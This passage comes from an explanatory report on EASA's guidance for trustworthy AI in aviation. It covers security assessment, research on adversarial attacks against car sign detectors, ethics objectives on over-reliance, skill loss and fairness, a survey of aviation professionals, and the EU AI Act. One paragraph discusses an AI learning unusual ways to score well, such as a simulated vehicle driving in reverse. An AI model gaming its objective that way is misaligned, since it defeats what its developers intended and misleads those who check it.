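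EASA adjusts all three objectives to the security assurance level, a measure of how rigorous the security work must be. Depending on the level, the applicant may need to meet an objective with independent checking, meet it without independent checking, or negotiate with the authority over how fully to meet it.

### Why protections age

Tests against known attacks provide little evidence about how a system will withstand future ones. EASA notes that no commonly recognised protection for machine learning has proved effective in all cases, and warns that the initial protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. The warning seems right for a frozen network, which may stay the same for years while researchers publish new attacks.

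EASA therefore wants systems that can withstand unforeseen attacks and fail "safely and securely". In the landing aid, a check could compare the detected runway's position with the airport map and remove the guidance if they disagree. Because the check would look for an attack's effect rather than the attack itself, it should remain effective for longer than a filter trained on past attacks. It would still depend on a trustworthy map and a trustworthy estimate of the aircraft's position.

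In July, ENISA (2026) published initial recommendations for dealing with "machine-speed threats". According to CISO Community's summary, *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* (2026), the most advanced AI models shorten the path from discovering a weakness to exploiting it, and models anyone can download may reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reported a similar warning from ENISA in November.

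These warnings are more about software weaknesses in general than about attempts to fool cameras. They still matter for the landing aid because most of its software is conventional. If attackers can exploit a flaw in that software within days, a fix that takes months to approve will come too late.

### Fooling the detector and fooling the car

Road vehicles provide the best measurements of how an attack on a model affects the surrounding system. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving. Most other researchers tested only the model that detects the sign.

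In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined whether attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs with patterns from three published attacks and filmed them from the road at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They measured how often four detectors missed the signs at each distance and put those rates into a driving simulator. The simulated car had tracking, planning and control software, and drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times in each setting.

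The attacks hid the sign from the detector about 45% of the time on average, and 71% in the best case. But wherever the car stopped for an ordinary sign, it also stopped for the altered one. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One detector still recognised the altered sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

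The researchers next redesigned the attacks to target the distances at which missing the sign would matter. The car then failed to stop at the sign in about 70% of runs on average. One attack's success rate against the detector rose only from 41% to 62%, but at 35 mph the car went from never crossing the stop line to crossing it in all ten runs.

Even the original result of zero depended on the rest of the car. With different tracking settings, one unmodified attack succeeded in up to half the runs at 35 mph when the car braked gently, and in none when it braked hard. The researchers also tested a patterned T-shirt meant to hide a pedestrian. The original pattern led to collisions in about 47% of runs and the redesigned one in about 82%, so attacks on detectors can be dangerous even without a redesign.

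Several of the same researchers later tested real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They drove four car models from popular brands past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs. The manufacturers' software was secret, so they made the attacks using publicly available detectors. Three attacks, two detectors and the signs each car could read gave 30 combinations, and they tested each one three times.

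The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for attacks transferred between academic models. The overall rate understates the risk to the vulnerable car.

The researchers suggest that the rate is low partly because some cars keep detected signs in memory. Three of the four cars stored a sign after detecting it for as little as one second, and still had it in memory a minute after it disappeared. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas an attack that plants a fake sign has to succeed only once.

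A simple invented calculation shows how much this matters. If a car has *n* independent chances to detect a sign and an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, then:

probability of hiding a real sign = *pⁿ*

probability of planting a fake sign = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

With 20 independent chances, an attack that works 90% of the time hides the sign all 20 times in only about 12% of cases, while an attack that works 10% of the time plants a fake sign at least once in about 88% of cases. Real chances are not independent, which makes the difference smaller, but a design that protects well against one attack can still make another easier.

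However, memory doesn't explain the test results very well. The car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that failed had it. With only four cars, the difference in results could easily come from their detectors.

The commercial tests also provide little evidence about what the most capable attackers could do. The cars moved at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, the researchers judged success by the dashboard display, and nobody tailored the attacks to the cars. The simulation suggests that tailoring can matter a great deal, although it used software that the researchers could inspect. An applicant for the landing aid would need tests with the real camera, tracker and display, and tests with attackers who know how the system works.

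### Where safety and security conflict

The landing aid switches its guidance off when an image looks unfamiliar. This is a sensible response to a fault, but it also lets anyone who can dazzle the camera turn the guidance off. On a clear day the pilot can carry on by eye, so the damage is small. It could be much greater for the drone fleet that EASA imagines at Level 3A, where a single operator ends the flight of any drone that raises an alert. An attacker who could trigger false alerts might ground the whole fleet at once.

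A safety assessor may treat false alerts as a nuisance with a known rate, but a security assessor has to consider that an attacker could trigger many of them at the worst moment. Making the alert less sensitive would weaken the attack but miss more genuine faults. Where the design allows it, a better solution is a fallback that does little harm even when someone triggers it repeatedly, such as landing a drone at the nearest suitable site.

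Explanations create a similar conflict. Under objective EXP-16, users should be able to get an explanation, or more detail about one, when they need it. The landing aid's enlarged picture of the runway helps the pilot notice a mistake, but it could also help an attacker with a second-hand unit see how each change to the scene moves the corners. Without the picture, pilots would lose a protection, and the attacker could still learn a good deal from the displayed deviations. It seems better to keep the picture and restrict access to the more detailed engineering records.

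Freezing the model has a security cost too, because an attack developed against one unit should then work on all of them.

### Analysing failures and attacks together

Separate teams could easily miss these conflicts, so some organisations combine the two analyses. Italian Ministry of Defence (2020) guidance on military airworthiness includes a "Cyber FMECA", which adds security threats to failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). In an FMECA, engineers list the ways each part can fail, trace the effects and rank how critical they are. A combined version can also cover whether someone could cause each failure deliberately and whether the existing protection would still work. The table illustrates this for the landing aid.

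| Failure | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Protection against accidents | Value against an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced corners | Brief glare | Lasting change to the scene | Comparison with earlier frames | Low, because every frame contains the change |
| Wrong runway position in the map | Corrupted file | Tampered update | Checksum, a number calculated from the file | Low, because the attacker can recalculate it; a digital signature is better |
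| Loss of guidance | Unfamiliar image | Dazzled camera | Pilot flies by eye | High in clear weather |

Like any part-by-part analysis, the method can miss an attack that combines several small failures, each of which looks harmless in its own row. It can also miss an attack in which no part fails, such as when the tracker correctly follows a convincing fake runway. The rows are also hard to rank, because a failure rate and a judgement of an attack's difficulty have no common unit. A team could score both from one to five and multiply each score by severity, but the result would look more precise than it is.

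Leveson's STPA handles combinations better because it starts from unsafe control actions. For each one, such as steering towards the wrong runway, the analyst can look for both deliberate and accidental causes. But STPA doesn't measure how difficult an attack would be, so analysts still need a security risk assessment alongside it.

### What lies outside the assessment

IS-01 covers only security risks that affect safety. The theft of pilots' flight records from the landing aid's developer would normally fall outside it, although data protection law would apply and EASA treats privacy as an ethical matter. Theft of the model is less clear-cut because it can affect more than the company's intellectual property. EASA warns that probing a model also gives attackers insights for more harmful attacks.

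Other exclusions could affect safety directly. According to the scope reproduced on GlobalSpec, an aviation standard on security methods does not cover public navigation services such as GPS, or physical attacks on the aircraft. If the landing aid used GPS to check the network's output, a false signal could make the aid reject good guidance, and the applicant would have to address that risk some other way.

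EASA's 2020 changes to its certification rules may also not cover a misleading pattern painted on the ground beside a runway, because they concern "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction". The AI guidance does ask applicants to consider evasion, so it covers a risk that a company following only the older rules might overlook.

An assessment of the product can also miss weaknesses in the company that makes it. The EU's newer information security rules for aviation organisations, known as Part-IS, address this. According to EASA, they apply from 16 October 2025 to organisations such as aircraft designers and manufacturers, and from 22 February 2026 to airlines, air traffic service providers and authorities, including EASA itself. According to Mondaq's *Civil aviation cybersecurity*, each organisation needs a security management system suited to its size and risks. It must assign responsibilities,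 assess risks that could affect safety, detect and respond to incidents, and report them.

In July 2025, EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2025/014/R* amended the agency's guidance on managing these risks. EASA's December 2025 edition of the rules also includes new requirements for ground handling companies.

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard, may help with choosing protections. It describes measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, and gives criteria for judging whether a measure achieves its goal. These criteria would be useful for IS-03, where EASA currently leaves much of the choice of tests to the applicant.

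Part-IS matters especially for data poisoning, because the poisoning could happen in a labelling office years before the first flight. An inspector who examined only the finished landing aid would find correctly installed software and a network that passed its tests, but not the altered labels, which would be in the contractor's files if the contractor had kept them.

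## How the EU's ethical requirements become questions about a system

For its ethics-based assessment, EASA adapted the questions in a general EU checklist for AI to aviation. The assessment is meant to find problems such as a landing aid that leaves its pilots unable to land without it, even if the aid is accurate and well protected against attackers. Another example is a program that treats some trainee pilots unfairly when it rates them, which can happen without ever causing an accident.

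### From four principles to a checklist

According to Emanuilov and Dheu's *Flying High for AI* (2021), a legal analysis of EASA's first AI roadmap, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group had 52 members from academia, civil society and industry. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, are recommendations with no legal force. They start from fundamental rights and set out four principles:

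- **Respect for human autonomy:** people who deal with an AI system should stay in control of their own decisions.
- **Prevention of harm:** AI should not cause harm or make it worse, and harm includes damage to someone's dignity or mental integrity.
- **Fairness:** AI should spread benefits and costs justly and avoid unfair bias, and people should be able to challenge its decisions.
- **Explicability:** developers should be open about what a system is for and what it can do, and should explain its decisions as far as possible.

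EASA calls the fourth principle "explainability", which is a little narrower. A company could explain every output of a system and still conceal the system's purpose.

Nobody can inspect a product for an abstract idea like fairness, so the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI drew up seven requirements. In 2020 it added the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which breaks each requirement into questions a company can ask about its own system.

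Privacy is an example of how the steps connect. A loss of privacy is a harm, so the Expert Group linked the requirement on privacy and data governance to the prevention of harm. One ALTAI question under that requirement is whether developers used personal data to train or develop the system. EASA attaches this question to objective ET-03, which requires the applicant to comply with data protection law. As evidence, the applicant can supply a record of what it did or a data protection impact assessment (a study of how the use of personal data could affect people).

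Training the landing aid raises few privacy problems because pictures of runways rarely identify anyone. Recordings made in service are more sensitive because they would show how well each pilot flew each approach.

### Where the seven requirements go

For each requirement, the first table shows where EASA deals with it in Issue 02 and which principle the Expert Group linked to it most closely. Objective ET-01, which requires an ethics-based assessment, covers every requirement in the table.

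| EU requirement | Related principle | Where EASA deals with it | Specific objective | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Respect for human autonomy | Mostly objectives elsewhere in its framework | ET-02 | EASA |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | Safety and security assessments, learning assurance | None | EASA |
| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | Data protection law; security objectives for non-personal data | ET-03 | Data protection authorities; EASA expects the applicant's confirmation |
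| Transparency | Explicability | Data recording, explanations, training | None | EASA |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Learning assurance, monitoring in service | ET-04 | EASA, where safety is at stake |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness, prevention of harm | Mostly the specific objectives | ET-05 to ET-08 | EASA; other authorities for effects on work, society and democracy |
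| Accountability | Fairness | Development records, quality assurance, audits | None | EASA for audits and risk management; others for the rest |

The second table lists the eight objectives. EASA has not published an ethics-based assessment of the landing aid, so the right-hand column is illustrative.

| Objective | What the applicant does | Landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| ET-01 | Carries out an ethics-based assessment of any system that uses machine learning | Works through all seven requirements and records which ones don't apply |
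| ET-02 | Ensures that the system carries no risk of over-reliance, attachment, addictive behaviour or manipulation | Tests whether pilots notice misplaced guidance |
| ET-03 | Complies with data protection law | Limits who can see recordings of a pilot's approaches |
| ET-04 | Avoids unfair bias that could harm performance and safety | Records that the network classifies runways and not people |
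| ET-05 | Tells end users that they are dealing with AI and whether it records personal data | Puts both facts in the manual |
| ET-06 | Analyses effects on the environment and human health over the whole life cycle, and reduces them | Estimates the energy used in training and any increase in flights |
| ET-07 | Identifies new skills that users need and fills gaps in training | Teaches pilots to check the corners in the enlarged picture |
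| ET-08 | Assesses the risk that users lose existing skills, and plans training to prevent it | Schedules regular approaches with the display off |

Under ET-06, the applicant considers aircraft noise and fuel consumption as well as electricity use. The applicant also considers rebound effects, in which an improvement leads to more of the activity that causes the damage. If the landing aid made small airfields easier to use, more aircraft might fly there, exposing nearby residents to more noise. EASA acknowledges that there is no agreed international method for measuring the environmental impact of software.

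Robustness and transparency have no objectives of their own because EASA considers that its technical work already covers them. For example, the safety assessment addresses the ALTAI question about fallback plans, and data recording addresses the question about tracing a recommendation to a particular model. Applicants therefore avoid doing the same work twice, and the questions go to engineers who can answer them.

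But a question can lose part of its meaning when it is adapted. One ALTAI question concerns a system that learns "novel or unusual methods to score well" on its objective. In ALTAI, this follows a question about learning in service, so EASA answers that it does not accept such learning. Yet the imaginary delivery vehicle that drove everywhere in reverse would have learned to do so in a simulator, before its developers froze its parameters. EASA will need a better answer now that Proposed Issue 03 covers reinforcement learning.

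EASA also changed or dropped some questions. It removed one about telling users the benefits of a system, because the answer does not affect safety risk. In its view, questions about access for people with disabilities add no requirements, since aviation products typically serve people with specific licences and skills. This reasoning is reasonable for a cockpit display, but less so for software that office staff or passengers might use at an airport.

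### What ethics adds to safety

Suppose a private pilot lands 100 times a year and uses the landing aid every time. If the guidance switches off on one approach in 50, the pilot has to land without it about twice a year. If the developer reduces this to one approach in 500, the pilot has to land without it about once every five years. The improved system is better on almost every flight, but the pilot gets less practice for when it fails.

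The safety assessment rated the loss of guidance as probably Minor because the pilot could fly by eye. That rating depends on a skill the product may erode, so a thorough safety assessment would also consider skill loss. The ethical concern goes beyond safety, because a pilot who spent years learning to land well has reason to object to losing that skill even if the system never fails.

Under ET-08, the applicant works out which skills users must keep and gives them ways to practise, for instance in a simulator. EASA expects stricter measures at Level 2B than at Level 2A. It suggests evaluating skills at the end of the training programme, when they are likely to be at their best. A test six months later would be a better measure of skill loss. EASA also mentions refresher training, but a private pilot has no employer to arrange it, so the applicant may be able to do little more than recommend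 it.

A second kind of problem arises when a user is formally in charge but can't judge what the system does. For example, a tool might tell an air traffic controller how to separate two aircraft and allow ten seconds to reject the advice, when checking it properly would take a minute. The tool might meet its safety targets if it is right often enough and other protections catch its mistakes, but the controller would still be answerable for decisions that nobody in that position could assess.

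EASA told Asia-Pacific authorities in 2026 that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking whether the expected human role is realistic. The European Cockpit Association is stricter. According to Halldale, it wants AI systems to be open to scrutiny and considers "black boxes" whose decisions nobody can understand or track unsuitable. The designer of the controller's tool could make it show its advice earlier. If that is impossible, it would be more honest to classify the tool as making the decision itself and to hold the organisation that installed it responsible.

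### Reliance and over-reliance

EASA accepts reliance on an AI-based system but not over-reliance, and separates the two by whether the end user can oversee the system. A pilot who follows the landing aid but can't tell when it is wrong is over-relying on it. EASA distinguishes both from attachment, which is an emotional bond. Attachment is hard to imagine with two indicators on a display, but more plausible with a virtual co-pilot that holds conversations.

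The definition has the advantage that engineers can test it. EASA wants the applicant's tests to verify that end users can perform oversight. A simulator could show pilots guidance that leads to one side of the runway and measure how quickly they react.

People don't always use a capacity they have. The operator in the Tempe crash could have seen the pedestrian in time by watching the road. A pilot using a landing aid may also be able to look outside but stop doing so after 200 good approaches. By EASA's definition this is still reliance, although most people would call it over-reliance. A test won't reveal this behaviour if the pilot is alert and knows that something is about to go wrong.

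The definition can also be too strict. A pilot flying in cloud has to trust the instruments over their own senses and can't check them by looking out of the window. This is acceptable because the aircraft has independent instruments that the pilot can compare. "Oversight" therefore has to include help from other equipment, or much ordinary flying would count as over-reliance.

ET-02 is even more demanding, because it requires the applicant to ensure that the system "bears no risk" of creating over-reliance. EASA adds that it will not accept systems with even the potential to do so. No other part of the trustworthiness analysis requires zero risk. Regulators accept a very small probability even of failures that could destroy an airliner. Taken literally, the objective would rule out the landing aid, because any guidance good enough to be useful might lead someone to rely on it too much.

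No test could demonstrate the absence of risk either. If an applicant tested 60 randomly chosen pilots and none over-relied on the display, the true share of pilots who would do so could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. The test also would not show whether those 60 pilots would over-rely on the display after a year.

One could defend the "no risk" wording as a statement of intent that designers may not trade some manipulation of pilots for better sales. An outright ban makes sense for manipulation and addiction because a designer can leave those features out. But over-reliance is a side effect of a system doing its job well, so a limit would work better. The limit could be the largest acceptable share of inserted errors that pilots miss, measured again after months of use. It would also let the applicant address too little trust, which EASA recognised in 2026 as something operators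 may have. A pilot who ignores correct guidance on a bad approach is also in danger.

### Unfairness that causes no accident

EASA lists assessing training performance as one possible use of AI. Suppose 1,000 competent trainees take a radio test, and a program that transcribes speech determines who passes. The program learned from recordings in which some accents are rare.

| Group | Competent trainees | Pass | Wrongly fail |
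|---|---|---|---|
| Accents common in the recordings | 900 | 855 (95%) | 45 (5%) |
| Accents rare in the recordings | 100 | 75 (75%) | 25 (25%) |
| All | 1,000 | 930 (93%) | 70 (7%) |

These figures are invented. Competent trainees in the smaller group fail five times as often as the others, which the 93% pass rate does not show. Everyone who passes can do the job, so no aircraft is in danger, but 25 people may lose a career.

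Under ET-04, the applicant must avoid unfair bias only as far as it could harm performance and safety. An applicant could argue that the bias in this program has no such effect. A strict assessor could reply that failing a quarter of the competent people in one group is poor performance, but the objective mentions performance and safety together, so the applicant's argument is defensible.

The people harmed are the trainees whom the program rates, and they are also hard to place in EASA's scheme. For fairness, the agency considers the people who develop or maintain a system and its end users, who in this case are the examiners. ALTAI also covers "subjects", the people a system affects without their using it. EASA takes this word to mean the general public, though trainees are not simply members of the public, and it does not require applicants to identify subjects.

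EASA's treatment of fairness relies heavily on learning assurance, in which developers check that data are representative and correct. These checks would help with the accents, which EASA gives as an example of diversity that data should reflect. They would not help if the program had learned from marks given by prejudiced examiners in the past. Those marks could be a complete and accurate record of the examiners' decisions, and the program would still reproduce the prejudice.

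ALTAI contains further questions that could expose this, such as whether the developer consulted the affected communities and measured fairness with numbers. EASA considers both unnecessary. It reasons that its definition of fairness, taken from EU non-discrimination guidelines, already takes all communities into account, so an applicant who adopts it needs no metrics. This is the weakest reasoning in the ethics guidance, because a definition of fairness can't show that a program is fair, just as a definition of a correct landing can't show that a landing aid is accurate. Fairness metrics can also be simple to calculate, as in the table above, which took only a few lines of arithmetic.

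The limit itself is reasonable because EASA is an aviation safety agency, with no mandate to enforce equality law and probably few staff who know it well. If it refused approvals on grounds outside its powers, it would lose in court. The company must also obey discrimination law whether or not EASA asks about it.

But EASA has no general power over privacy either, so under ET-03 the applicant confirms that it has followed data protection law, and another authority judges whether it has. EASA could ask for the same kind of confirmation about discrimination without having to decide what is fair.

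### Questions for other authorities

Other subjects besides fairness also extend beyond EASA's powers. If a system affects working arrangements, society or democracy, EASA says a competent European or national authority would assess the applicant's answers. EASA also leaves others to decide whether outside auditors should examine ethical concerns. It includes an overview of the items it expects other authorities to handle.

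An overview in a concept paper can't require a labour inspectorate to do anything, and the inspectorate may never learn that the question exists. An applicant could file an answer saying that a rostering program changes crews' working lives, and receive EASA's approval before anyone competent to judge that answer had read it.

How much this matters depends on the subject. Data protection authorities exist throughout the EU and can impose fines, so handing privacy to them is a real transfer. Working conditions fall to several bodies, including inspectorates, courts and works councils, and a problem could get lost between them. No authority is obviously responsible for a system's effect on democracy, but a landing aid hardly has one. The most worrying cases lie in the middle, with software that monitors, rates or schedules staff. (Some of these gaps may narrow as the EU's AI Act takes effect.)

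As a modest improvement, EASA could ask which authority has received each outstanding answer and record this in the approval file, so that an empty entry would be visible.

### Assessment by the developer

The Expert Group designed ALTAI for self-evaluation, and under ET-01 the applicant carries out the assessment. A company has obvious reasons to find its own product ethical, and even an honest company may not know how to assess it. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers and users of high-risk AI, as well as experts. It found that many of those who develop, sell or use such systems do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically, and that awareness of the different rights remains low.

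Aviation companies also carry out their own safety assessments, so self-assessment alone does not make the ethics work weak. But the safety assessments follow detailed criteria, and an authority with experienced engineers examines the results. An inspector can ask for the calculation behind a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, but has much less to question in a statement that a system "raises no fairness concerns". EASA also expects organisations to assess ethical aspects continuously, under a provision called ORG-04 that appears in agency slides published by ICAO, the UN's aviation body. This helps with problems that emerge slowly, such as skill loss, but the organisation is still assessing itself.

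Emanuilov and Dheu object to treating trustworthiness as a feature of an AI application. They argue that people trust the institutions that evaluate and approve a product, so only those institutions can be trustworthy. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, after which critics questioned the independence and soundness of the FAA's approval process.

This objection is persuasive for passengers, who don't know a neural network's test results and have to trust whoever checked them. It is less persuasive for pilots, who use the product directly and learn something about its reliability. The quality of an authority also depends partly on whether the products it approves have the properties it says they have. The objection is better taken as a warning that a completed checklist is only as reliable as the body that reviews it.

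In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, made a broader criticism of documents like the Expert Group's. He argued that medicine can put similar principles into practice because it has supports that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of serving the patient, follow long-established professional norms, have tested ways of turning principles into decisions, and answer to courts and professional bodies. Without these, developers who all commit to "fairness" can still build very different systems.

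In the radio test, for example, one developer might want both groups to pass at the same rate, while another might want competent trainees in both groups to be equally unlikely to fail. If one group has had less practice and so contains fewer competent trainees, these aims require different programs, and the principle of fairness does not determine which is right.

Aviation is closer to medicine in this respect than most AI development is. Pilots and controllers hold licences, nearly everyone in the industry shares the aim of avoiding accidents, and an authority can refuse approval. Where an ethical question overlaps with safety, as skill loss does, these institutions give the principles some force. But they developed to prevent accidents, so they help much less with a fair radio test. An inspector could therefore verify compliance with objectives ET-03 or ET-08 without a theory of ethics,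 but would struggle with ET-04.

### What aviation professionals think

EASA has also surveyed people in the industry on how they feel about AI. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports that the survey was open for three weeks until January 2024 and had 231 valid respondents. EASA sent it to its AI community and shared it through digital channels. About 81% of the respondents were men, 78% described themselves as senior, 76% worked directly with AI-based systems and 17% worked for national aviation authorities.

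The respondents read eight imaginary scenarios and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The overall score for each scenario is the average of the three.

| Scenario | Overall score | A notable rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI on the ground monitors a lone pilot's heart, brain activity and eye movements | 4.18 | Trust that the data stay private: 3.86 |
| AI takes over and aborts a landing | 4.46 | Acceptance: 4.27 |
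| AI assists with aircraft maintenance | 4.36 | Trust: 4.19 |
| AI allocates airport terminals to airlines, with possibly biased results | 4.88 | Comfort: 5.17, the highest of all |
| AI assigns crew to flights using data on family, social habits and leisure | 4.56 | Acceptance: 4.20 |
| AI recognises speech in radio communications | 4.43 | Trust that performance data stay private: 4.11 |
| AI replaces controllers' work, and their skills may fade | Lowest of the eight | Comfort: 3.62 |
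| AI works in a team with a controller | 4.71 | Trust: 4.59 |

The average over all scenarios was 4.4, combining comfort (4.58), acceptance (4.34) and trust (4.28). The middle of the 1 to 7 scale is 4, although Berlenga takes it to be 3.5. The overall result was therefore only slightly positive, and respondents' trust in the privacy of pilots' medical data was slightly negative.

The detailed answers on pilot monitoring suggest that respondents held clear and opposing opinions, although Berlenga concludes that they had no clear opinion and were not strongly polarised. Only 12.5% of those who rated their comfort chose the neutral answer, while 13% were not at all comfortable and 18% were totally comfortable. In this scenario, the average is near the middle more because respondents disagreed than because they were unsure.

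Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74%) rejected at least one scenario, although the report's summary and EASA's web page on the report, *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, both give the figure as two thirds. People who rejected a scenario could explain why, and Berlenga sorted their answers into 2,395 items. About 30% concerned the AI-based system itself, such as its performance, 28% its effects on people, 11% the use of data and 6% threats to aviation safety. The 6% probably understates the concern for safety, since doubts about a system's performance are often about safety too.

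Respondents worried most about losing skills. They were sure that controllers who stopped practising would lose their competence and be unable to recover the situation if the technology failed. This is an expectation, not a measurement, but it comes from people who know the work. Asked who should be accountable when a human works in a team with AI, respondents put the organisation that deploys the system first, at 39%, and the human end user last, at 6%.

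Opinion on regulation was much firmer. Waller's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a set of EASA slides, reports that the share who wanted rules ranged from 80.5% for terminal allocation to 98.3% for teaming with AI.

### What acceptance can show

The sample limits what EASA can conclude about the whole industry, because people who follow EASA's work on AI and volunteer for a survey about it may be more enthusiastic or more worried about the technology than their colleagues.

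Even a perfect sample of respondents would not show whether a system is ethical. The terminal scenario received the highest score although its description included possibly biased results. That bias would probably harm particular airlines, and few respondents would have suffered from it. People find it easier to accept unfairness that falls on someone else. A majority could be comfortable with the radio test for the same reason, since 90% of the trainees have the common accents.

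People can also reject something harmless because it is new to them. Several of EASA's scenarios describe technology that no respondent had used, and a clear demonstration might change respondents' minds even if the system stayed the same.

Acceptance is better evidence when the respondents are the people affected and the harm lies partly in how they experience it. If pilots find constant measurement of their brain activity intrusive, that is a reason against it, and engineers can't refute it with test data. Rejection can also reveal a practical danger, because pilots who resent a sensor may try to get around it. The written reasons are therefore more useful than average scores such as 3.86, because an applicant can address a specific concern like "my employer might see this data".

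EASA also plans to survey the general public, but it was still preparing the survey in July 2026, according to the Romanian news article *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială* (money.ro, 2026). The survey will present five scenarios: automatic drone landings, traffic planning before flights, predictive maintenance, aircraft that taxi themselves, and airport planning, including gates and delays. The results will not decide whether EASA can approve a system, and for the reasons above they should not. Passengers can say how much human control they want, but most are badly placed to judge whether a pilot could exercise it.

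### How the objectives are changing

Berlenga says that EASA intends to use the survey in Proposed Issue 03 and in its binding rules. EASA plans a preliminary assessment of ethical risks, followed by measures to reduce them where necessary. In Issue 02, it had also promised that the next issue would cover data governance and the consultation of workers and their representatives before a system is introduced.

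Waller's slides show the direction of the rules that EASA proposed in November 2025. They list three specific aims, all different from the objectives in Issue 02.

The first is to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias during operations, in both the data and the trained models. It drops the words that limited ET-04 to performance and safety. If the final rules also omit that limit, they would clearly cover the radio test, and EASA would have to judge fairness itself or find someone who can.

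The second aim is that a Level 2 system must carry no risk of creating attachment, encouraging addictive behaviour or manipulating the user. Over-reliance is no longer on this list, which removes a demand nobody could meet. EASA may intend to deal with over-reliance through its human oversight requirements, where a measurable limit would fit better. But the landing aid is at Level 1A, so this aim would not apply to it, even though simple displays can also encourage dependence.

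The third, which is new, is that a Level 2 system and its concept of operations must not have "socially unacceptable characteristics". An applicant would need to know who decides what is unacceptable, and by what standard. If surveys were the only basis for deciding, the terminal software with its possibly biased results would pass more easily than any other scenario EASA tested.

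## How the principles became law, and for which sectors

The Expert Group's 2019 guidelines were not binding, but the EU has since turned much of their content into law. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include safety components of many regulated products, and software for sensitive decisions about people, such as hiring. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

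### From seven requirements to Articles 9 to 15

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process. Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must also write technical documentation (Article 11), make the system log events automatically (Article 12) and give deployers instructions that explain the system's limits (Article 13). Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against poisoned data and inputs made to mislead the model.

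| EU requirement of 2019 | Main counterpart in the AI Act | What has no full counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14; a ban on harmful manipulation | Emotional attachment, loss of skills |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, for the quality of data | Privacy, which stays with data protection law |
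| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13 | Little, for deployers; less for the people affected |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Articles 9 and 10 | Consulting affected groups |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None in Articles 9 to 15 | Nearly all of it |
| Accountability | Articles 11 and 12; quality management and incident reports | Compensation, which stays with liability law |

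The environment is the clearest omission from the seven articles. A provider could double its system's electricity use without breaching any of them, and the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct on the subject. By contrast, EASA's objective ET-06 requires an applicant to analyse and reduce environmental effects.

The Act is less strict than EASA about over-reliance. Article 14, which Waller quotes, requires that the people overseeing a system can stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. A provider can meet this requirement, but nobody could meet the one in EASA's ET-02, which allows no risk of over-reliance. Still, awareness alone is weak protection, because a pilot may stop checking a reliable display even when they know that people tend to do this.

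### One process for health, safety and rights

EASA has separate assessments for safety, security and ethics, while Article 9 puts risks to health, safety and fundamental rights into a single process that continues for as long as the system is in use. This process would apply, for example, to a hypothetical medical device that checks CT scans of the head for signs of bleeding and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list.

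1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the program as intended. A scan with a missed bleed might wait for hours.
2. The provider estimates and evaluates these risks, and also those of foreseeable misuse. Busy doctors might treat a low place on the list as an all-clear.
3. The provider evaluates any further risks that appear in data from service, such as more errors with a new type of scanner.
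4. The provider adopts measures against the risks. It must first reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, then control what remains, and also inform deployers and train them where appropriate.

The provider has to test the program against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, much as EASA wants thresholds set before approval. The provider must also consider whether the program is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

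After all this, the remaining risk must be judged acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The double test matters. Suppose the program misses 4% of bleeds in adults and 15% in children, and children account for 2% of all bleeds. The overall miss rate is then about 4.2%, which looks almost the same as the rate for adults. A provider that treats missed bleeds in children as a separate hazard can't hide them in that average. (One that defines its hazards broadly might.)

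Timelex's *Navigating Compliance Considerations Under the AI Act for AI-Driven Medical Devices*, a law firm's guide, likewise describes a continuous process that reduces residual risks to an acceptable level. But Article 9 sets no figure for what is acceptable, and the provider makes the first judgement. For injuries, sector practice may supply a figure, such as one failure in 10 million hours. Fundamental rights have no equivalent figure, so two honest providers could reach different conclusions about the same bias. It is also unclear whether an acceptable level of risk is enough to make a system trustworthy.

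Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a hospital bought the program and then dismissed half its radiologists, Article 9 would not cover much of the added danger. Uber made a similar staffing cut when it went from two operators in each car to one.

Combining the three kinds of risk helps because the provider has to consider how its measures affect each other. The landing aid's switch-off helps against faults but gives an attacker an easy target, and that conflict would be harder to overlook in one process than in two separate files.

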